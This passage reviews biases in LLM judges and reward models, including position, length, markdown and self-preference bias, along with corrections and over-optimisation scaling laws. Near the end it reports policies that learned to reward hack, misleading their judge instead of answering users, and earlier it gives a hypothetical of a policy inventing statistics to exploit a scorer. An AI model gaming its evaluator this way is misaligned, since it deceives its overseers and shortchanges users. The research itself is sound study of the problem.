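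A simple model explains why the quality gap matters. Let d be the judge's preference for response A over response B, measured in log-odds, and let b be the bonus that a response gets for being listed first. A negative b favours the second position. The log-odds of choosing A are then

A listed first: d + b

A listed second: d − b

Suppose the bonus b is 1. If A is much better, with a preference d of 3, the judge picks it 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second. If A is only slightly better, with d = 0.5, the judge picks it 82% and 38% of the time, so the more likely verdict changes with the order. The order has this effect whenever d is smaller in size than b.

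Feng and colleagues compared easy and hard pairs of answers. The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, while the hard pairs came from six answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash to the same question. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard pairs. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of hard cases, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no overall bias in the MT-Bench audit. People were also inconsistent, on up to a third of pairs.

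The hard pairs resemble those in online training, where one policy writes both responses. If training also makes the policy's responses more alike, the flip rate could rise during the run. A benchmark that compares different models may therefore underestimate the flip rate in online training.

### Which position wins

Some judges favour the response listed first and others the one listed second. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked three judges to compare news summaries in both orders. The table counts pairs in which the same position won both times.

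| Judge | First position won both times | Second position won both times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |

They also estimated the size of each judge's bias. When two summaries are equally good and the judge picks a winner, their estimates imply odds in favour of the summary shown second of about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini, and close to even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures are specific to the task and prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far less consistent on creative writing.

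*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the opposite direction for GPT-4o-mini, a preference for the first position. The response labelled A won most of the 50 trials on 21 of 29 questions. However, the paper also describes randomising the order in each trial, so it is unclear whether "A" refers to a position or to a particular response. If it refers to a response, GPT-4o-mini may simply have preferred that response. With so few questions, the study is weak evidence that the direction reverses between tasks, but a developer still can't assume that a judge favours the first position.

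### What the bias does to training labels

The effect of position bias on training depends on how the pipeline orders the responses. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs, and the order determines its verdict on 200 of them. On the other 800, it picks the better response 90% of the time.

If the pipeline puts the responses in random order and asks the judge once, the labels on the 200 order-dependent pairs are random, and about half of them are wrong. The judge then labels about 720 + 100 = 820 pairs correctly. The extra errors don't favour any particular kind of response, so they act as noise and average out over many pairs.

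Noise still weakens the training signal. If every pair compared the same two kinds of response, a reward model would learn a reward gap of log(0.82/0.18), or 1.52, from labels that were 82% correct, and 2.20 from a judge that was right on 90% of all pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai also found that flipping labels at random harmed iterative DPO considerably.

A fixed order can cause a systematic error. Suppose two models are equally good, and the pipeline always lists one model's response first. The judge splits the 800 consistent pairs evenly, but its bias gives all 200 order-dependent pairs to the first model. That model wins by 600 to 400, and DPO learns to favour whatever distinguishes its responses. Collecting more pairs reinforces the error. If the pipeline always lists the longer response first, the policy learns to write longer responses even if the judge has no preference about length.

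The damage depends on the flip rate when the order is random, and mostly on the overall bias when the order is fixed. If each position had won 100 of the 200 order-dependent pairs, the two models would have tied at 500 each. Even then, the labels could be systematically wrong on particular topics, for example if the judge favoured the first position on coding questions and the second on essays.

Some online methods sample both responses independently from the current policy. Listing them in the order they were generated already randomises their positions, so it causes no systematic error. Shuffling matters more when the pipeline compares the policy's responses with those of the starting model or another source.

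Position bias can also distort benchmark scores. A standard way of loading RewardBench for prompted judges lists the chosen response first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to avoid this.

### Averaging both orders

Randomising the order costs nothing, but it leaves the noise. Judging each pair in both orders removes much of it at the cost of twice as many judgements. In the simple model above, the two log-odds average to

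((d + b) + (d − b)) / 2 = d

*BayesJudge* (Zhang et al.) proves that a judge's verdict from a single order is not enough to distinguish a real preference from a position bonus. Combining the verdicts from both orders cancels the bonus, leaving only the judge's preference.

Guo's and Lee's teams averaged probabilities instead of log-odds, which also removes the dependence on order but loses information when the bias is strong. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, averaging the probabilities gives response A 60%, close to the 62% from averaging the log-odds. With a bonus of 4.7, the size estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, response A's probabilities in the two orders are 99.5% and 1.5%, which average to just over 50%, so a real preference looks like a tie. Averaging the log-odds still gives 62%, but it requires the judge's token probabilities, which most of the providers in the audit didn't make available.

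The bonus doesn't cancel completely if it depends on which response receives it. If being listed first adds 2 to response A's log-odds but only 1 to response B's, the average log-odds for A are d + 0.5, so A keeps an undeserved advantage. Averaging also doesn't remove any preference unrelated to position, such as a preference for longer responses.

### Calling a tie when the verdicts disagree

If a judge gives only a written verdict, a developer can run the comparison with the two responses in both orders, accept the verdict if it stays the same, and otherwise call a tie. Developers using DPO usually discard tied pairs.

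The discarded labels provide little information. On JudgeBench, the four models that Shaik and colleagues tested chose the correct response in the original order for 60 to 69% of the pairs where swapping the responses didn't change the verdict, but for only 47 to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is about chance.

However, the rule can require many judgements per label. Qwen3-8B flipped on 199 of 534 JudgeBench pairs. Judging every pair twice takes 1,068 judgements and leaves 335 labels, or about 3.2 judgements per label. The remaining pairs also tend to have larger differences in quality, so the policy gets less guidance on close choices.

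Shaik's team tried to avoid the second judgement by predicting flips from the model's internal activations just before its verdict. Given one JudgeBench pair that flipped and one that didn't, their predictor correctly identified the flipped pair 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer could use it to judge twice only the pairs likely to flip. However, it needs access to the model's internals, and the study didn't measure how many judgements it would save.

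### Scoring responses separately

Scoring responses one at a time removes position from the judgement. It takes two judgements per pair, the same as comparing the pair in both orders.

But scores can be close together. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two responses to a question differed by only 0.19 on a 10-point scale.

The order of the score options in a rubric can also influence the judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged the descriptions of a five-point scale so that each score appeared equally often in every position. An impartial judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Reordering the options alone changed which response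 ranked highest on 15 to 41% of prompts.

Averaging scores over several random option orders reduces position bias, but it brought scores closer to human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. For judges that improved, averaging over three orders, which requires three judgements per response, gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affected the results, so developers may need to shuffle the criteria too.

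### Making the judge more consistent

A developer can also train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders. With reinforcement learning on pairs that have known answers, as in J1, the judge can be rewarded only when it is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response is right in only one order, so it gets no reward. Random guessing is rewarded a quarter of the time, instead of half the time when each order is scored separately.

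Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning made most of the specialised judges they tested more consistent. Fine-tuning requires training data and access to the model's weights, and a developer has to repeat it whenever the judge changes. Afterwards, though, a consistent judge may need only one judgement per pair.

Prompting can help without training. In the same study, inconsistency fell by 16.1% when judges wrote their own criteria before comparing responses. Feng's team suggests that a judge without explicit criteria applies different standards from one pair to the next. Combining the verdicts of several judges improved results by up to 15%, but every extra judge adds to the cost.

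A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 changed its verdict on 10.6% of pairs when the responses were swapped, and Qwen3-Max on 43.0%. Yet Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over both orders, Kimi-K2.6 agreed with human preferences 55.9% of the time and Qwen3-Max 58.8%. A judge trained only for consistency could learn to make the same mistake in both orders.

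## Length, style and self-preference bias

Judging each pair in both orders doesn't correct a judge's preference for long responses, bullet points or text from its own model family.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is hard to measure because longer responses are often better. An explanation with a worked example is longer than one without, and a reader may prefer it because of the example. If a judge picks the longer response in 65% of pairs, the judge may be biased toward length, or the longer response may have been better in those pairs. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers have to change the length while keeping the substance the same.

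### Padding one response and cutting another short

Soumik (2026) tested how five judges respond to length. The study shares its main title, *Judging the Judges*, with the work on position bias by Shi, Ma and colleagues. For 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash lengthened answers from about 64 words to about 178 by adding elaboration but no new facts. A judge that scores only substance should call a tie or slightly prefer the original. For 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut complete answers of about 485 words to roughly 40% of their length. In these pairs the longer response is better, so a good judge should pick it.

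The length and style scores below are the share of verdicts that favour the longer or formatted response minus the share that favour the other response. They run from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge would score about zero.

| Judge | Preference for the longer response, expansion pairs | Picked the complete response, truncation pairs | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
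| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges recognised a complete answer, but Llama and the two Gemini models also rewarded padding. GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured padding. Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is weak evidence, because it means only six more verdicts for the shorter response than for the longer one. A judge choosing at random would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly half the time. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much too large to be due to chance.

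Another flaw is that in 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini's "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored every verdict by which response was actually longer, so in these 16 the original counted as the longer response.

### Formatted text against plain prose

To measure style bias, Soumik showed the judges 50 pairs of texts, each in both orders. The texts in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Every judge except GPT-4o clearly preferred markdown. For Claude and the two Gemini models, this preference was much stronger than any preference for length, while for Llama the two were about equal.

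Markdown might be easier to read, so two people, one of them the author, judged 30 of the pairs to check whether readers also prefer it. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, they were nearly indifferent to markdown, which suggests that a judge that picks it 97% of the time is biased.

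The preference also depended on the subject. Claude always favoured markdown on mathematics and factual questions. On creative writing, it had no overall preference, while GPT-4o preferred prose. Bullet points and headings may well help more in a technical answer than in a story, so some of the measured bias could be reasonable. A policy trained on such verdicts would still learn to format every technical answer, even where plain prose works just as well.

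### Favouring one's own model

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses from its own model or related models beyond what their quality warrants. If the judge model also writes the best answers, it should often pick its own.

Soumik's design makes it hard to separate self-preference from a correct judgement of quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same 50 questions, with matching instructions about depth and style. The judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model families. But the two models wrote their answers independently, so one answer could be more accurate or complete, and a judge that preferred its own family's answer might have picked the better one. Another 100 pairs include responses from GPT-4o and Llama, which lets those models judge their own family's work, but these answers could also differ in quality.

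Separating a judge's bias from real differences in quality requires an outside reference. Suppose Gemini and Claude judge the same 100 pairs of responses, with one response from each model in every pair. Gemini picks its own response 62 times, while Claude picks Gemini's 54 times. The gap of eight shows that at least one judge favours its own responses, but not which one. If people pick Gemini's response 56 times, Gemini's self-preference is about six points and Claude's about two. For questions with a known answer, a researcher can check how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. The researcher can then compare this with how often the judge accepts other models' wrong answers.

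A model can favour its own answers for more than one reason. If it calculates the square root of 36 as 7 both when answering and when judging, it will mark its own wrong answer as correct. Better arithmetic would fix this. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found evidence that self-recognition is another cause. When they fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured that text more strongly.

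For training, self-preference matters most when a pair contains responses from different models, as in many fixed datasets. In online training, the same policy usually writes both responses, so a general preference for that policy's responses cancels out. A judge can still favour whichever response sounds more like its own, and over many updates this could pull the policy towards the judge's style.

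### Reward models that penalise length

Reward models have length biases too, though not always in the expected direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced an incorrect answer (about 184 words), a correct answer (about 171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words on average). A good reward model should prefer both correct answers to the incorrect one.

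The table shows how often each model did so, before and after a correction. The first is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small network. The AllenAI model comes from Malik and colleagues' work on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
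| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was nearly three times as long. The four newer models recognised concise correct answers fairly well, but their scores fell by between 7 and 25 points when the same answers were made verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this curation went too far. Mistakes or clumsy wording in the verbose versions could explain some of the drop.

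The correction changes the reward model's internal activations without retraining it. It works on h, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes a response's score. Fein and colleagues average these lists over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers, and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from every new response:

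h′ = h − (p · h) p

The last layer computes the reward from h′ instead of h. For the AllenAI model, the gap between concise and verbose answers shrank from 25 points to about 6. The DeBERTa model also lost its bias, but its rewards had depended on little else, so its accuracy on verbose answers fell to roughly chance.

Removing most of a bias had small side effects overall. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the AllenAI model losing 1.9 points. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

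The same method also reduces a related style bias, a preference for confident wording. The reward models preferred a correct answer to a confident wrong one 23 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The correction nearly eliminated this difference.

Fein and colleagues also looked for something like self-preference in reward models. They measured how characteristic each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models by comparing its probability under that model with its typical probability under the others. Rewards correlated only weakly with these measures, with a mean absolute correlation of about 0.1. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text more characteristic of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, although none used it as a base model. This looks more like a preference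 common to the reward models than a bias towards their own model families. It could also reflect quality, if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to assign higher probability to good responses than the other models do.

### Length in human labels

Human labels often favour longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that always picking the longer response matched the labels somewhat more often than chance in the preference datasets it studied. Labels don't record the reason for a choice, so annotators may have favoured longer responses for their useful detail, their length or both.

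A reward model can learn to prefer longer responses even if every annotator chose purely for content. If the longer response wins 60% of pairs, a model that learned only length would score it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher and would be more accurate on the training data than guessing. Filtering the data can weaken the link between length and the label, but it may also remove pairs where the extra content made the longer response better. Such filtering may be why the newer reward models penalise verbose but correct mathematics.

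### Twelve biases in judges and reward models

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompted judges with scalar reward models on JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of bias, including length, attractive formatting, confident wording and fake citations, but not self-preference.

Each test starts from a human-labelled pair of responses. For most style biases, a language model rewrites both, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks that the better response is still better. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change, so lower is better.

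Only nine of the 12 tests apply to scalar reward models, because the other three involve the order of responses or text outside the responses. The last column shows each model's average over those nine tests, weighted by the number of test pairs.

| Model | Type | Length | Formatting | Nine-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Prompted | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
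| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 22.5% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted | 41.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Prometheus 7B v2 | Generative, trained to judge | 51.2% | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 12.5% | 22.2% | 11.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 38.2% | 35.2% | 23.3% |

The large general-purpose prompted judges did best, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that such judges are more robust, but size explains much of their advantage. At 8 billion parameters, the Skywork reward model made about half as many of these errors as a prompted Qwen3 8B. The difference between the two scalar models in the table is just as large, so the training data may matter more than whether a judge writes text or outputs a number.

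The AllenAI model penalised verbose answers in Fein and colleagues' experiment, but here, lengthening the worse response and shortening the better one reversed 38% of its correct verdicts. The model may therefore score longer answers lower in mathematics but higher elsewhere. On RewardBench 2's more varied prompts, its scores correlated positively with response length (0.37). A correction based on mathematics could worsen such a model's bias on other tasks, and Fein and colleagues' correction raised that correlation to 0.44.

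Other tests add a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better response. This reversed 33% and 39% of the AllenAI model's correct verdicts, compared with 10% and 13% of Claude's. These figures probably overstate prejudice, because a judge might mark down any irrelevant opening sentence.

### Removing length from a win rate

Benchmark developers can leave the judge alone and correct its results statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each system's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Their method, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

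P(model beats baseline) = σ(a + b · tanh(ΔL / s) + d)

Here a is the overall quality gap between the model and the baseline, and ΔL is the difference in length between their responses. Dividing ΔL by s, the typical size of such differences, puts them on a common scale, and tanh stops extremely long responses from dominating. The fitted number b measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt.

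Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.9 and d is zero, and the model's response is longer by exactly s. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.2 + 0.69), or 71%. To remove the effect of length, the method sets the middle term to zero, which gives σ(0.2), or 55%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these adjusted predictions over all prompts.

This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But the regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If a model's longer responses win because they are more complete, b may include some of that advantage, and the correction then removes it.

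The method also estimates one effect of length for all prompts, although length may help on some and hurt on others. Fein and colleagues found this problem in a similar correction for reward models, which fits a single relationship between length and reward. Across all prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 before any correction. A policy trains on comparisons within a prompt, so a correction that works for a leaderboard may not help much in training.

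### Instructions and panels of judges

The simplest correction is to tell the judge to ignore length. Guo and colleagues showed that a judge can follow an instruction to prefer short responses, but ignoring length seems to be harder. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid verbosity bias, and its accuracy on pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one rose only from 56.2% to 57.6%.

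In Soumik's experiments, asking judges for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it raised the length score from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.06 for Claude, perhaps because padded responses give a judge more points to mention when it explains its verdict.

Combining the reasoning with a scoring rubric and judging in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. But its preferences for length and markdown were both slightly stronger than with the basic prompt, so better agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge has become less biased. The same combination lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse responses are superficially appealing.

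Using a panel of judges from different companies is a natural way to reduce self-preference, because each judge favours a different model family, but it does much less to reduce biases that the judges share. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured markdown, so a majority vote among them would probably favour it too. Soumik cites one earlier study that found diverse panels more reliable and another that found that discussion among several models can amplify some biases.

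### Training a judge on misleading examples

Zhou and colleagues train judges to resist bias by adding misleading examples to ordinary preference data. GPT-4o writes additional rejected responses that contain subtle errors but have an appealing feature, such as confident wording or extra length. The judge learns to prefer the correct response anyway. They train generative judges with reinforcement learning and scalar judges with a loss that compares the chosen response with several rejected ones at once.

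The share of correct verdicts that these biases reversed fell from 31.2% with ordinary training to 9.3% for a scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 33.3% to 12.2% for one built on Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy on general benchmarks changed by a few points in either direction. The Llama model gained 2.8 points on RM-Bench and lost 4.0 on JudgeBench. More misleading examples did not always help. A generative judge trained on equal amounts of ordinary and misleading data scored 53.2% on RMB, another judge benchmark, compared with 61.6% without the misleading data.

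The trained Llama model's results suggest overcorrection. It was right on 77.2% of the original pairs but on 83.7% of the pairs with misleading features, whereas a judge that had learned to ignore those features should do about equally well on both. In the training data, GPT-4o emphasised these features only in rejected responses, so a judge could lower its loss by treating confidence or citations as signs of a bad answer. Such a judge would also penalise a good answer for being confident or citing a source.

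### Checking the verdict with another model

Yang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) leave the judge unchanged and add a second model, the bias detector. It reads the responses and the judge's verdict, then writes out its reasoning about whether bias influenced the verdict. If it detects bias, the judge receives this reasoning and judges again. The loop ends when the detector finds no bias or a set limit is reached. Developers can use this method with judges whose weights are not public.

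On the verbosity test, an 8-billion-parameter detector raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.6% to 91.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 22.6% to 87.0%. The test is extreme, however, because the correct response is just the final answer to a mathematics problem, about two tokens long, while the wrong one is a full solution of about 139 tokens. A judge that picks the wrong response may therefore prefer an explained answer to a bare number, which isn't quite the same as preferring padding.

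On the verbosity tests that Yang and colleagues took from outside benchmarks, the gains were much smaller. The table averages eight judges.

| Benchmark | No detector | 8B detector | 14B detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 68.1% | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| JudgeBench | 70.5% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

Some judges got worse with the 8-billion-parameter detector. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on JudgeBench. The larger detector improved every judge on both benchmarks.

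Some of the improvement may come from a second assessment of the answer rather than from correcting bias. The detector is a reasoning model that compares the responses in detail, so it can point out which one is wrong. With only the detector's yes-or-no finding, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original verbosity test rose to 76.4%, compared with 91.2% with the full reasoning. A useful comparison would give the judge the same model's assessment of the two responses without mentioning bias.

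Training a detector to reason also protects against overcorrection. Yang and colleagues trained another detector to output only a yes-or-no label, and it did well on the original test. But its accuracy fell to zero on a new set of pairs in which the longer answer was always correct. It had apparently learned to treat any preference for a longer answer as bias. The detector trained to reason stayed accurate on the same pairs. A similar test would be useful for Zhou and colleagues' judges, using good answers that are confident, well formatted or long.

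Each check takes about 1.5 seconds and costs roughly $0.0024. Checking all 1,536,000 comparisons in a run like the one by Guo and colleagues would cost about $3,700, so the delay to each update may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

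## What happens to a model trained against each signal

Tests of a preference signal's bias and accuracy mostly use responses that already exist. Training is a harder test, because the policy keeps changing towards responses that score well, and some of those scores are too high.

Suppose two scorers each agree with human labels on 90% of pairs, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other is wrong only when the worse response contains an invented statistic. A policy can't learn to exploit the first scorer's errors, but it can raise its score under the second by inventing statistics. Invented statistics could then appear in most of the policy's responses, even though they misled the scorer on only a tenth of the labelled pairs. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

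The same thing can happen without any training, just by choosing among more responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a small reward model to pick the best answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a much larger one in place of human judgement. From ten candidates, the small model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the larger model scored at 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the larger model scored at −0.34.

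### The over-optimisation laws for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this effect over many prompts. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They optimised against each proxy with best-of-n sampling or PPO and scored the results with the gold model.

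Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty's β. In both laws, α sets how much quality the policy gains as it begins to change, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink and then reverse.

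Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent random noise, part of any gain in score comes from the noise. When quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality. This lowers α. But if the noise is normally distributed, a higher score still means higher quality on average, so noise alone can't explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of β, to staleness, where the responses are unlike those the reward model learned from.

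The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

log d = α/β − 1

and the gold score there is β · d. The fitted coefficients appear only in plots, so take α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. Then log d = 1.5, d is 4.48 and the KL divergence is about 20. The predicted gold score is 0.90.

| KL divergence | Predicted gold score |
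|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 200 | −0.42 |

At a KL divergence of about 148, the policy is no better than the starting model, and beyond that it is worse. The peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 70 and raises the best score from 0.90 to 1.34. A policy can therefore train much longer against a slightly more robust reward model before its quality starts to fall, but a small error in estimating β puts the stopping point far from the true peak.

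In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was almost the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as reward models grew. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

The KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same quality, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be carried over to the other.

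The law also gives a rough value for retraining the reward model on new labels. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β · d · log k

With the coefficients above, covering d = 4.48 in two stages instead of one would add 0.62, for a total of 1.52. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage and that the distances of the stages sum to the total distance. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

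### What later work changed

A policy can over-optimise even without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the scaling law for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The law fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Verbosity bias is only part of the problem, because correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

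Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for the achievable gain instead. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the largest possible gain is roughly

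σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm appears because the best of n draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed that from the best relevant response among those 2M.

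If p is 1, log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. With 500 times as many labels, the ceiling rises by only 40%, and the KL divergence worth allowing about doubles. Letting the KL divergence exceed log(pM) can't raise the ceiling, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They recorded the best gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward model without label noise, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The diminishing returns are clear, but the square root is less certain, because plain log M fitted the smallest model slightly better when the labels were noisy.

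These experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy. With 8,192 candidates, the KL divergence is about 8, and PPO can reach much higher values. The formula supports increasing the KL budget slowly as labels accumulate, but developers can't use it to calculate the budget for a PPO run.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models as scorers. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on those scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that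 gave a higher reward the closer their score came to the gold judge's.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge before training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and what happened during training.

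| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, not shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

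A judge's agreement score predicted poorly what happened to policies trained against it. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it ended up reward hacking. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but training against them led to opposite results.

With non-reasoning judges of every size, the judge's own scores climbed towards 9 while the gold judge's scores fell, a pattern familiar from reward models. With a larger judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest non-reasoning judge, and all four runs ended in reward hacking.

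The gold judge's scores for policies trained against the reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it had learned to get high scores by misleading the judge instead of doing what users asked. The judge's instructions already warned about responses crafted to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the warning failed.

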